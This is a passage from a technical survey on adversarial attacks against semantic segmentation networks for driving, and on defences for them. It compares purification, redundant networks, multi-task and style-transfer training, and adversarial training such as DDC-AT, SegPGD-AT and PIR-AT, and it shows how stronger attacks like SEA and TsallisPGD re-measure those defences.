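All of these figures are for classification, where a network only has to recognise one main object in the purified image and nearly everything else can change. Adaptive tests of diffusion purifiers on segmentation or street scenes are hard to find. The closest result in driving is the lidar purifier of Gkillas and colleagues, which uses no diffusion model and was tested only against a fixed attack. Applying the classification figures to Cityscapes would therefore be guesswork, but some of the differences are predictable.

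A classifier can still recognise a dog whose outline a purifier has slightly changed, but in segmentation, moving a kerb or a pedestrian by several pixels lowers IoU and may mislead the planning software. A diffusion model can also invent detail. It restores what is common in its training images, so it may replace an unusual object, such as a lost tyre, with plain road. This can happen on clean frames too, and clean mIoU would barely change because it is pooled over two million pixels per frame.

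Dai and colleagues say that simple backgrounds such as sky are the worst case for their blurring, but that these areas hardly affect the predicted class of a photograph. In street-scene segmentation, however, sky and road are themselves classes and cover much of the frame. An attacker who wants the network to label empty asphalt as an obstacle only has to change its output in that region.

Image size is also a problem. The ImageNet purifiers work on images of 256 × 256 pixels, and a Cityscapes frame has 32 times as many pixels. Shrinking the frame to a height of 256 pixels would reduce a pedestrian 24 pixels tall to 6. Cutting the frame into tiles keeps the detail but creates seams and removes context that helps the model identify blurred shapes.

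Some differences favour the defender. The attacker has to find one perturbation that changes many labels on most random draws of the purifier's noise, which is harder than finding one that flips a single label. If it had the computing time, the vehicle could also purify a frame several times and take a majority vote on each pixel's label. Small objects would benefit least, because their few pixels depend on the same local noise and are likely to be mislabelled together.

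Holding the purified image closer to the input could correct misplaced outlines, but results with classifiers suggest that it also weakens the defence. GDMP, a purifier that guides each step towards the input, kept only 24.06% accuracy under attack in Lee and Kim's test, about half of DiffPure's. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this weakness to the guidance restoring the perturbation. Segmentation needs the purified image to match the input more closely than classification does, so a purifier for driving would have less freedom to remove the perturbation.

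## Segmentation networks designed or trained to resist perturbations

A segmentation network that tolerates perturbations needs no restored image, so it avoids the problem of keeping every outline in place during purification. An ordinary white-box attack also needs no changes to target this kind of defence. However, most early results came from attacks with only one to ten gradient steps, which can miss damaging perturbations.

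### Several scales and several networks

Arnab and colleagues attacked eight existing architectures to see which features made them more robust. On Pascal VOC, the most robust was a version of Deeplab v2 that processes the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size with the same weights and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel. Arnab and colleagues expected a perturbation computed at one size to do less harm at another, because convolutional networks respond differently to the same image at different sizes.

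They tested this with the iterative attack at ε = 8. The table shows what percentage of its clean mIoU each version kept for each size at which they computed the perturbation.

| Version tested | Computed at 50% | Computed at 75% | Computed at 100% | Computed at all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 18.0 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 20.0 |
| 75% only | 99.5 | 17.9 | 89.9 | 20.4 |
| 100% only | 100.0 | 79.0 | 15.5 | 16.8 |
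| All three | 99.6 | 90.2 | 91.9 | 21.5 |

A perturbation computed at one size has little effect at the others. But an attacker who computes the gradient through all three sizes can find a perturbation that works at each almost as well as one made for that size. The multi-scale network then keeps 21.5%, only 6 points more than the full-size version keeps under its own attack. Its advantage against a one-step attack was 15 points (53.1% against 37.7%), so a one-step test greatly overstates the design's robustness. Bär and colleagues chose ICNet for their driving experiments partly because it also takes its input at several scales, but it still failed against perturbations of 8 grey levels.

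Networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, were also more robust. Under the iterative attack, FCN8 kept 26.4% of its clean score with a residual encoder and 15.2% with VGG16, which has no such connections. Arnab and colleagues left the reason open. Size mattered less than they had expected from work on classifiers. On Cityscapes, the 1.5-megabyte E-Net was about as robust as Dilated-Net, which is 341 times larger, so a network small enough for a car is not necessarily less robust.

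They also found that a conditional random field, a component that encourages similar neighbouring pixels to take the same label, helped against untargeted attacks. They likened this effect to defences that mask the attacker's gradient, so an attack designed for the conditional random field could remove the gain.

*On the Robustness of Redundant Teacher-Student Frameworks for Semantic Segmentation* (Bär, Hüger and colleagues, 2019) runs three networks in the vehicle: a fixed teacher, a fixed student, and a second student that keeps learning while the car drives. The changing weights are meant to make it harder for an attacker to compute a perturbation. A loss called inverse feature matching helps make the students robust, presumably by pushing the adapting student's internal features away from those of a fixed network. For perturbations computed on the fixed student, the share of clean mIoU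 retained on Cityscapes rose from about 35% to about 80%.

A year later, Bär, Klingner and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Semantic Segmentation by Redundant Networks*, adjusted that loss layer by layer and added a vote among the three networks. They report about 50% mIoU under the strongest attacks, compared with 1% to 2% for an unprotected system, while mIoU on clean images stayed at about 75.7%.

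A majority vote works if the perturbation fools only one of the three networks. The protection therefore depends on perturbations transferring poorly between the networks and on the attacker not knowing the adapting student's current weights. An attacker who can rewrite every pixel from inside the vehicle could probably read those weights too, and could then compute one perturbation against all three networks, much as Arnab and colleagues did with three scales. Three differently trained networks should be harder to fool together than one network at three scales, but the 50% figure does not measure how much harder.

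### What else the encoder learns

A network may also become more robust if its encoder learns another task alongside segmentation. In *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020) added a second decoder that estimates the depth at each pixel. They expected the encoder to benefit because it could then also train on unlabelled video, which is available in much greater variety. They trained depth estimation on 28,937 images from the driving dataset KITTI, and segmentation on only 2,975 labelled frames from Cityscapes.

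The depth decoder needs no distance labels. The network predicts the depth of the current frame $x_t$, and another network predicts how the camera moved between this frame and a neighbouring one, $x_{t'}$. From both predictions, the training program works out where each point should appear in the neighbouring frame and rebuilds the current frame from those pixels. If the depth is wrong, the rebuilt image $x_{t'\to t}$ does not match. The loss for pixel $i$ is

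$$\min_{t'}\left[\frac{0.85}{2}\Big(1-\text{SSIM}_i(x_t,\,x_{t'\to t})\Big) + 0.15\,\big|x_{t,i}-x_{t'\to t,i}\big|\right]$$

where SSIM is the structural similarity that DriveGuard also used, and the last term is the average difference over the three colours. The minimum runs over the previous and the next frame, because an object may hide a point in one of them but not in the other. A small extra term keeps the depth map smooth except at edges in the image.

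The two tasks meet in the shared encoder, which receives a weighted sum of their gradients:

$$g = (1-\lambda)\,g_{\text{depth}} + \lambda\,g_{\text{segmentation}}$$

Klingner and colleagues train a segmentation network together with a depth decoder. The decoder is removed after training, so the network takes no longer to run in the car. They report higher mIoU than for the same network trained on segmentation alone, on clean Cityscapes frames and under random noise, a one-step attack and PGD.

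*Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020) later compared several of these defences on the segmentation network PSPNet. Under a two-step attack on Cityscapes, the undefended network scored 26.2% mIoU. A multi-task defence that appears to be the depth method scored 38.4%, and the teacher-student methods of 2019 and 2020 scored 41.6% and 47.9%. A two-step attack is weak, however, and *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) states that a strong attack can completely fool the network trained with depth.

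A recent proposal changes the training pictures instead. Convolutional networks tend to recognise objects by local texture more than by shape, and small perturbations alter texture most easily. Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, therefore repainted the Cityscapes training frames in the styles of random paintings. This scrambles the texture but leaves the outlines, and hence the labels, in place. They used a method that passes the street scene $c$ and the painting $s$ through a trained encoder $f$ and gives the scene's features the painting's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

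$$z = \sigma(f(s))\,\frac{f(c)-\mu(f(c))}{\sigma(f(c))} + \mu(f(s))$$

A decoder turns $z$ back into an image. Most versions also cut each frame into 4 to 32 irregular cells and give each cell its own style, or leave some cells unpainted.

They trained DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, and SegFormer, a transformer that can relate distant parts of the image, from scratch. They attacked both with single gradient steps of 2 to 32 grey levels, either away from the true labels (untargeted) or towards the least likely class (targeted). Compared with training on the original frames, training on repainted frames raised the share of clean accuracy retained under attack by up to 58% for the untargeted attack and 61% for the targeted one. DeepLabV3+ did best with only a quarter or half of the 16 cells repainted, while the number of cells hardly mattered for SegFormer.

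The results do not fit the shape explanation very well. Hamscher and colleagues also trained networks on frames smoothed by a diffusion filter that removes texture but keeps edges. By their measure, these networks relied on shape more than any others, yet they were the least robust to the attacks. The half-repainted versions of DeepLabV3+ relied on shape less than the fully repainted ones but withstood attacks better. Variety in the training images may therefore matter more than reliance on shape.

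SegFormer's results also suggest that the attack was too weak. After training on repainted frames, SegFormer kept about 80% of its accuracy under the untargeted attack, and larger perturbations did almost no further damage. Under the targeted attack, accuracy even rose with larger perturbations, which Hamscher and colleagues attribute to the single step overshooting. Athalye and colleagues list the absence of further harm from larger perturbations as a sign of a failing attack. An iterative attack might remove most of the gain in robustness.

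Repainting also lowers accuracy on ordinary frames, mostly for rare classes. With all 16 cells repainted, DeepLabV3+'s clean mIoU fell from 74.4% to 63.4%. The score for road fell by about 1 point, but the scores for motorcycles fell from 59.7% to 33.9%, traffic lights from 70.6% to 52.6%, and people from 81.7% to 73.2%. With half the cells repainted, overall mIoU fell only to 71.1%.

### Training on attacks as they are made

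None of the methods so far trains the network on computed attacks. Adversarial training does so at every step. In the form that Mądry and colleagues introduced, adapted to segmentation, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_k|\le\varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{HW} \text{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)_i,\, y_i\big)\right]$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image and CE is the cross-entropy at pixel $i$. The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation changes the weights θ to reduce the loss on the attacked images, averaged over the training data. The program can only approximate the maximum, usually with a few steps of PGD, and has to recompute it for every batch because each update changes the network.

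A network trained on weak attacks learns to resist only weak attacks. Gu and colleagues describe how this happens when classifiers are trained on one-step attacks. The network can learn to mask its gradients, and it can even score higher on one-step attacked images than on clean ones, because the perturbation reveals the correct label. Researchers have found ways to make one-step training work for classifiers, but according to Gu and colleagues, these methods do not work well for segmentation, where a single step fools too few pixels.

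Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for segmentation networks because the attacker has to change the labels of a whole frame at once. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this took more than 100 steps. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, about as much computation as one ordinary training update. If half of each batch consists of attacked images, an attack of $n$ steps multiplies the training computation by about $1 + n/2$, which is 2.5 for three steps and 51 for a hundred. The first studies used attacks of three or seven steps.

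In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) used a more thorough form of adversarial training for image classification. They trained networks on ImageNet using only adversarial images, with ε = 16 grey levels and 30 PGD steps per update. Training a 152-layer network took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

They also changed the architecture, having observed that a perturbation too small to see in the pixels grows as it passes through the layers, until features activate in parts of the image that contain nothing relevant. They inserted four blocks that average similar features across the image, as the non-local means filter tested by Bär and colleagues averages similar pixels. Averaging can also remove useful detail, so the result passes through a learned 1 × 1 convolution, and a residual connection adds it to the original features.

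The attacks targeted the full network, including the denoising blocks, so the gains did not depend on hiding the blocks from the attacker. The blocks raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% under a 10-step PGD attack and from 39.2% to 42.6% under a 2,000-step attack. These attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder for the attacker than causing any error. A control version with the 1 × 1 convolution but no averaging did worse than every averaging version, even a simple 3 × 3 mean, so the additional weights do not explain the gain.

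Still, most of the robustness came from the adversarial training. Xie and colleagues also ran a test at ε = 32 with perturbations from the five best attackers in a 2017 competition, who had designed them without access to the defences. They counted an image as correct only if the classifier withstood all five. Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser, which had won the defence side of that competition, scored 0.04%. The adversarially trained network scored 43.1% without denoising blocks and 46.4% with four of them.

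Xie and colleagues did not test segmentation. Their best block compares every location with every other. At an eighth of full resolution, it compares about 600,000 pairs for a typical ImageNet image but more than a billion for a Cityscapes frame, so a driving network would need a version that uses less computation.

### Dividing the pixels and reweighting them

Xu and colleagues made the first broad study of adversarial training for segmentation. Their standard version fills half of each batch with clean images and half with attacked ones, so that the network stays accurate on both. They generated the attacks with three steps of BIM, which is PGD without the random start, and let each pixel value change by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just under 8 grey levels.

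They then tried to reduce the conflict between the two halves. Some pixels keep their label when the program attacks the image, and others change. A pixel that changes lies near a boundary between classes, and its clean and attacked versions look very different to the network. Xu and colleagues argue that training one set of output layers on both versions from the beginning makes learning harder. Their method, dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training (DDC-AT), therefore adds two temporary branches on top of a shared encoder:

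- The main branch learns from all attacked pixels and from the clean pixels whose label survives the attack.
- The auxiliary branch learns from the clean pixels whose label the attack changes.
- The mask branch learns to predict which clean pixels belong in the auxiliary branch.

At each training step, the program attacks the image, compares the label maps before and after, and marks every pixel that changed. These marks are the mask branch's training labels, so nobody has to annotate anything. If $p$ is the predicted mask, with 1 for pixels that should go to the auxiliary branch, the combined output is

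$$o = p \odot o_{\text{auxiliary}} + (1-p)\odot o_{\text{main}}$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. As the network becomes more robust, fewer clean pixels change their label, and the rest move to the main branch. By the end of training, almost all of them are there, and the engineer can discard the other two branches. The finished network is no larger or slower than the original.

These are the mIoU percentages that Xu and colleagues reported for PSPNet on Cityscapes, with a step size of 0.01:

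| Training | Clean | 2-step BIM | 4-step BIM | 6-step BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 26.2 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Standard adversarial | 69.0 | 46.7 | 32.9 | 25.8 |
| DDC-AT | 71.7 | 50.2 | 34.7 | 28.7 |

DeepLabv3 gave nearly the same figures, with DDC-AT scoring 71.3% on clean frames and 29.0% after six attack steps. The separate branches add 2 to 4 points, while adversarial training itself accounts for most of the improvement. The two-step column overstates the robustness of all the networks, because two steps of 0.01 use only two thirds of the perturbation budget. DDC-AT still lost 6 points between four and six steps, so its score had not levelled off.

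Withholding the weights from the attacker made little difference. Xu and colleagues computed six-step perturbations on adversarially trained DeepLabv3 networks and applied them to PSPNet. PSPNet trained with DDC-AT kept 32.3%, only 3.6 points more than when the attacker used PSPNet's own gradients. Both networks had trained on the same frames, which helps the attacker, but the result suggests that attacks without the weights can still do harm.

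Gu and colleagues worked on the attack used in training. Ordinary PGD is inefficient for segmentation because it keeps trying to increase the loss on pixels that are already mislabelled. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the true class's score has size $1-q$, where $q$ is the probability that the network gives the true class. A correctly labelled pixel with $q$ = 0.9 therefore has a gradient of size 0.1, while a badly mislabelled one has a gradient of almost 1, so mislabelled pixels dominate the direction of the next step.

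Their attack, SegPGD, splits the loss $L_i$ of each pixel by whether the current label is correct:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}} L_i + \frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}} L_i, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

At step $t = 1$ of $T$, λ is 0 and only correctly labelled pixels count. λ then rises towards one half, where correctly and incorrectly labelled pixels have equal weight. Ignoring the incorrectly labelled pixels throughout does not work well, because some of them return to the correct label once the attacker stops targeting them.

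For training (SegPGD-AT), Gu and colleagues split each batch in half, attack one half with SegPGD and add up the losses on both. They compared this with plain PGD at the same number of training steps, again using PSPNet on Cityscapes. The numbers are mIoU percentages at ε = 8/255:

| Training (attack steps) | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
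| Ordinary | 74.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| PGD (3) | 71.3 | 28.8 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| SegPGD (3) | 71.0 | 33.5 | 25.2 | 19.2 | 13.0 |
| PGD (7) | 69.9 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 22.8 |
| SegPGD (7) | 70.2 | 27.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 23.1 |

The reweighting adds 9 points under the 100-step attack with three training steps, but only 0.3 with seven. Going from three steps to seven with plain PGD adds almost 19 points, so the reweighting seems mainly to make up for too few training steps.

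The ranking also depends on the number of attack steps in the test. Networks trained with three steps do better than those trained with seven against a 10-step attack, but far worse against a 100-step attack. Xu and colleagues used at most six steps in their Cityscapes tests. When Gu and colleagues ran a 100-step attack on the published DDC-AT network, it kept 13.0%, the same as a network trained with three-step SegPGD.

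### Nearly all the clean accuracy

DDC-AT kept 96% of PSPNet's ordinary score on clean images, and SegPGD-AT kept 95% to 96%. These scores are suspiciously high given results with classifiers. After adversarial training, the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' 152-layer network on clean images fell from 78.9% to 62.3%, and the version with denoising blocks fell from 79.1% to 65.3%. Their perturbation budget was twice as large and their batches contained no clean images, so a segmentation network need not lose as much, but a loss of 3 or 4 points is still surprisingly small.

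Robust networks inevitably lose some accuracy on faint objects. The distant pedestrian in the purification example is 15 grey levels darker than the road, so an image halfway between that scene and the same scene without the pedestrian differs from each by at most 7.5 levels. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can turn either scene into this image, and no network can label it correctly for both. A network that is robust at 8 levels must therefore mislabel either the pedestrian or the empty road. Such objects cover few pixels, so we cannot infer from this argument alone how far the mIoU should fall.

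Learning to resist only the short attack used in training would also explain the networks' high clean accuracy. On Pascal VOC, a two-step attack lowered the score of DDC-AT's PSPNet from 76.0% to 75.6%, but a six-step attack lowered it to 33.8%. DDC-AT's training attack took three steps of 0.01 from the clean image, so it could change a colour value only by 0.01 or 0.03 in either direction, except where the gradient was zero or the value reached the end of the scale. A network trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images could learn to recognise this pattern and correct for it without becoming robust to other perturbations of the same size.

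Gu and colleagues' table partly fits this suspicion, since the two networks that held up best under 100 attack steps also had the lowest clean scores. But they lost only about 4 points on clean frames. Stronger attacks later broke both SegPGD-AT and DDC-AT.

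## Robust segmentation re-measured with stronger attacks

Gu and colleagues had already cut DDC-AT's mIoU on Cityscapes to 13.0% by running PGD for 100 steps. But adding steps is an inefficient way to find damaging perturbations, because the usual attack loss is dominated by pixels that are already mislabelled. From 2023 onwards, several groups designed better losses, combined many attacks and ran them on existing networks. Under these attacks, DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT lost essentially all their robustness on Cityscapes. The networks that kept some robustness either lost half their clean mIoU or were trained on datasets other than street scenes.

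### Why cross-entropy wastes the attacker's steps

As the last section explained, badly mislabelled pixels dominate the gradient of the summed cross-entropy. This does not hinder an attack on a classifier, because the attack succeeds as soon as the single label is wrong. In segmentation, however, each colour value affects many output pixels, and changing it may raise the loss at some and lower it at others.

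Write $u_y$ for the score of a pixel's true class and $p$ for the probability that the network gives it. (The symbol $q$, which stood for this probability in the last section, has another meaning below.) Croce and colleagues bound the gradient of the cross-entropy over the scores $u$ of all $K$ classes together:

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L\|^2 \;\le\; (1-p)^2 + (1-p)$$

Both bounds grow as $p$ falls towards 0. The loss has no upper limit, so it can keep rising while the number of mislabelled pixels stays the same.

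Suppose one colour value affects two pixels equally strongly, and let $p$ be the probability the model assigns to a pixel's true class. Raising the value would help to flip a correctly labelled pixel with $p = 0.9$, while lowering it would push a mislabelled pixel with $p = 0.1$ further from its true class. Cross-entropy weights each pixel's gradient by $1-p$, which is 0.1 for the correct pixel and 0.9 for the mislabelled one. PGD follows the sign of the summed gradient, so it lowers the value and flips no additional pixel.

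### Giving more weight to pixels that are still correct

The newer attacks change how much each pixel counts. SegPGD, as described in the last section, starts with only the correctly labelled pixels and gradually brings the others back. The attack in *CosPGD* (2023) uses a smoother rule. It multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the network's output and the correct label:

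$$w = \frac{\sigma(u_y)}{\|\sigma(u)\|}$$

where σ is the logistic function, applied to each class score. With two classes, a pixel whose true class scores 3 and whose other class scores −1 gets a weight of 0.96. If the scores are the other way round, the network has mislabelled the pixel and the weight is 0.27.

Croce and colleagues proposed three further losses. One of these, masked cross-entropy, ignores mislabelled pixels. An ignored pixel can return to its correct label, which makes the attack oscillate, a problem Gu and colleagues had also noticed. Masked cross-entropy still gave the lowest pixel accuracy of any single attack in 11 of Croce and colleagues' 18 tests. They suggest that it works best with large budgets, where most mislabelled pixels are too far from the boundary between classes to change back.

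The second loss targets mIoU. For any class, the intersection over union cannot exceed the share of that class's pixels with the correct label, because the denominator of IoU also includes false positives:

$$\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} \;\le\; \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Averaging the right-hand side over classes gives an upper bound on mIoU that weights each correct pixel in inverse proportion to the size of its class. The attacker therefore divides each pixel's masked cross-entropy by the number of training pixels in its class. If a dataset has 500 times as many road pixels as pedestrian pixels, each pedestrian pixel counts 500 times as much as a road pixel. This balanced loss produced the lowest mIoU of any single attack in 15 of the 18 tests.

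The third loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the true class's score has size

$$\tfrac12\; p\,(1-p)\,\log\frac{1+p}{p}$$

which goes to 0 as $p$ does. Confidently mislabelled pixels therefore fade out of the sum without a mask, while pixels near the boundary still count. Croce and colleagues point out that this would be a defect in an attack on a classifier, since a confident wrong prediction would then give almost no gradient. In segmentation it is an advantage.

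In May 2026, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, made the weighting adjustable. They use the Tsallis cross-entropy,

$$L_q = \frac{1-p^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

whose gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^{1-q}$. As $q$ approaches 1, the weight approaches 1 and the attack becomes ordinary PGD. At $q = 0$ the weight is simply $p$. In the two-pixel example, the correct pixel then has a pull of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the mislabelled one has 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so they cancel exactly. At $q = -1$ the weight is $p^2$ and the pulls are 0.081 and 0.009. The correct pixel now wins by nine to one, the reverse of the ratio under cross-entropy.

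The pull is strongest at $p = (1-q)/(2-q)$. Matyasko and colleagues raise $q$ steadily from $-2$ to 1, which moves this peak from 0.75 down to 0. The attack thus works first on pixels that the network labels correctly with some confidence and then on progressively less certain ones.

The table below applies these formulas to two mislabelled pixels. Each number is the pixel's pull divided by that of a correct pixel with $p = 0.9$. Only the ratio matters, because PGD discards the gradient's size.

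| Loss | Mislabelled, p = 0.1 | Mislabelled, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 9 | 9.9 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.2 | 0.68 |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.012 | 0.00001 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0 |

No single value of $q$ works best at every budget. Matyasko and colleagues attacked one of Croce and colleagues' robust networks with several fixed values. At a budget of 4/255, $q = 0.5$ did the most damage. At 12/255, $q = -1$ reduced accuracy to 31.5%, compared with 52.4% for ordinary cross-entropy. With the moving schedule, TsallisPGD had the best average rank of six attacks across 21 combinations of network, dataset and budget, though it was not the strongest in every combination.

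### The worst result over several attacks

Running several attacks and keeping the most damaging result for each image gives a tighter upper bound on worst-case accuracy than any one attack. Suppose attack A leaves 10% accuracy on one image and 60% on another, while attack B leaves 50% and 20%. Each attack alone leaves 35% on average, but using the stronger one on each image leaves 10% and 20%, or 15% on average.

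Croce and colleagues turned this into a standard test, the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). It runs APGD, a version of PGD that shortens its steps when progress stalls, for 300 steps on each of their three losses. For accuracy, SEA keeps the most damaging of the three perturbations for each image. For mIoU, the best choice for one image depends on the choices for the others, because the score pools pixel counts over the dataset. SEA therefore starts with the attack that gives the lowest overall mIoU, then goes through the images in random order and switches to another attack wherever that lowers the score further. The selection usually settles after five to ten rounds.

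SEA also starts its search with a larger perturbation budget than the real one. Croce and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes got stuck within the real budget even though larger budgets drove accuracy to zero, which meant the gradients were usable. SEA therefore runs the first 30% of its steps at twice the budget, the next 30% at one and a half times the budget, and the last 40% at the real budget, shrinking the perturbation to fit each time the budget drops. This worked better in almost every case than running the same number of steps at a constant budget or restarting from three random points.

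At 8/255, SegPGD left one adversarially trained network with 74.2% accuracy, the best of Croce and colleagues' single attacks left 73.9%, and SEA left 71.7%. The gap between SegPGD and SEA was larger for mIoU, which was 41.4% under SegPGD and 34.6% under SEA. The gap also grew with the perturbation budget. At 12/255, SegPGD left 45.3% accuracy and SEA left 28.1%. Increasing the number of steps from 300 to 500 lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points, so more steps would probably make little difference.

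Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024), assembled ten attacks. Four use losses from an earlier version of SEA. Two are variants of PGD that use Adam, a common optimiser for training networks. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other makes the network's scores as different as possible from the correct labels. The remaining four search for the smallest perturbation that makes the network fail, and the tester shrinks the result if it exceeds the budget.

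The measured robustness of the same network varies widely with the attack used. DAG with short steps, one of the smallest-perturbation attacks, left DDC-AT's DeepLabv3 with 45.3% mIoU on Cityscapes, averaged image by image, compared with 49.6% on clean frames. The same attack reduced an ordinary network to 5.5%, so this test alone would suggest that DDC-AT gives nearly complete protection. However, the similarity attack reduced DDC-AT to 0.64%, and the full set of attacks reduced it to 0.02%.

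All these attacks follow gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients could still appear more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that SEA lacks a gradient-free attack. No one appears to have run SEA or a similar set of attacks through a denoiser for driving images.

### DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT on Cityscapes

Halmosi and colleagues attacked the DDC-AT networks that Xu and colleagues had published. They trained new SegPGD-AT networks with Gu and colleagues' code because the original networks had not been released. They also trained versions using only adversarial images in each batch, whereas the original methods used half clean and half adversarial images. The table gives percentages for DeepLabv3 on the Cityscapes validation frames at 8/255, with mIoU pooled over the dataset in the usual way.

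| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | mIoU, clean | mIoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.08 | 0.00 | 66.96 | 0.00 |
| DDC-AT | 92.78 | 0.04 | 64.01 | 0.04 |
| PGD, half of each batch | 92.62 | 0.01 | 63.29 | 0.01 |
| SegPGD, half of each batch | 91.83 | 0.00 | 59.87 | 0.00 |
| PGD, whole batch | 84.69 | 48.38 | 34.79 | 15.73 |
| SegPGD, whole batch | 84.04 | 68.76 | 33.32 | 20.72 |

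Every network trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images failed completely. PSPNet gave nearly the same results. The clean scores are lower than in the original papers because Halmosi and colleagues shrank each frame to 1024 by 512 pixels and segmented it once. Both Xu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues had averaged predictions over overlapping tiles and, for clean images only, over mirrored copies.

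Gu and colleagues measured 13.0% for PSPNet trained with three-step SegPGD and 23.1% for the seven-step version, both under 100 steps of PGD. The new SegPGD-AT networks apparently used three steps, like the PGD networks they were set up to match, so the result contradicts the 13.0% more directly than the 23.1%. The seven-step version may have kept a little robustness, but there is little reason to expect this because it was still trained on half-clean batches.

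The perturbation does not need to be anywhere near 8 grey levels. Matyasko and colleagues attacked DDC-AT's PSPNet on Cityscapes with budgets of a single level or less, using 300 steps. At 1/255, TsallisPGD cut its accuracy from 94.9% to 4.1% and its mIoU from 64.7% to 2.1%. The accuracy left by the other attacks shows how much the loss matters:

| Attack on DDC-AT at 1/255 | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
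| Cross-entropy | 16.2 |
| SegPGD | 12.4 |
| TsallisPGD | 4.1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.8 |
| CosPGD | 3.0 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.7 |
| Best of several fixed q | 2.0 |

The newest attack has the best average rank overall but ranked fourth of the six single attacks here, which is a good reason to run several attacks.

DDC-AT does make the network slightly more robust. Under TsallisPGD perturbations of a quarter of a grey level, it kept 62.9% accuracy, while an ordinary PSPNet kept 7.2%. Halmosi and colleagues likewise found that networks trained on half-clean batches tolerated perturbations up to about half a level, and ordinary networks up to about a quarter. Neither amount matters for a camera that stores grey levels as whole numbers. Networks trained only on attacked images kept some robustness up to about 16 levels.

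An earlier study helps explain why the first tests were so favourable. In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) attacked the encoder's output as well as the final labels. They searched for a perturbation that turned the encoder's features towards a random direction, measured by cosine similarity, while also raising the cross-entropy. These attacks were crucial in breaking the PSPNet trained with DDC-AT. Halmosi and Jelasity concluded that the training had only obfuscated the gradients, the problem Athalye and colleagues had described in classifiers. This fits the suspicion that the network had learned to recognise the short attack used in training.

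### Starting from a robust classifier

Training only on attacked images does not guarantee robustness either. On Pascal VOC, Croce and colleagues trained a network for 50 epochs (passes through the training images) on adversarial images made with two PGD steps. SEA reduced the network's accuracy to zero at 8/255. The same number of epochs and steps had been enough to make ImageNet classifiers robust. Croce and colleagues attribute the difference to the attack problem being harder in segmentation.

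Engineers normally start with an encoder already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, add a decoder with random weights, and train both. Croce and colleagues' remedy is to start instead with an encoder from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, many of which are publicly available. They call the method PIR-AT, for pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training. Their main encoder was a small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Before segmentation training, it classified 49.5% of ImageNet images correctly under attack at 4/255, while an ordinary encoder of the same design scored 0%.

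Every image used in segmentation training is adversarial, made with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and the plain cross-entropy loss. Croce and colleagues also tried their new attack losses in training but found no improvement. They had expected this for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, because it gives less weight to the pixels a network most needs to learn from.

The following results are for the same architecture on Pascal VOC, measured with SEA at 8/255:

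| Starting encoder | PGD steps | Epochs | Accuracy, attacked (%) | mIoU, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 44.1 | 16.6 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 50.2 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 65.3 | 28.2 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 71.5 | 35.1 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 71.7 | 34.6 |

With five steps, the robust encoder reduces segmentation training by about five sixths, but it does not make the final network much more robust than long training from an ordinary encoder would. This reduction does not account for training the robust classifier, which someone else has already done.

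The five-step PIR-AT network has a clean accuracy of 92.7% and a clean mIoU of 75.9% (75.2% in some of Croce and colleagues' tables), compared with 93.4% and 77.2% for an ordinary network. DDC-AT had seemed to offer the same combination of high clean scores and robustness, so PIR-AT needed an independent check. Halmosi and colleagues measured 71.84% accuracy at 8/255 with their ten attacks, and Matyasko and colleagues got 71.2% by combining several values of $q$. Three groups using different attacks and slightly different image sizes therefore agree to within a point, unlike for DDC-AT.

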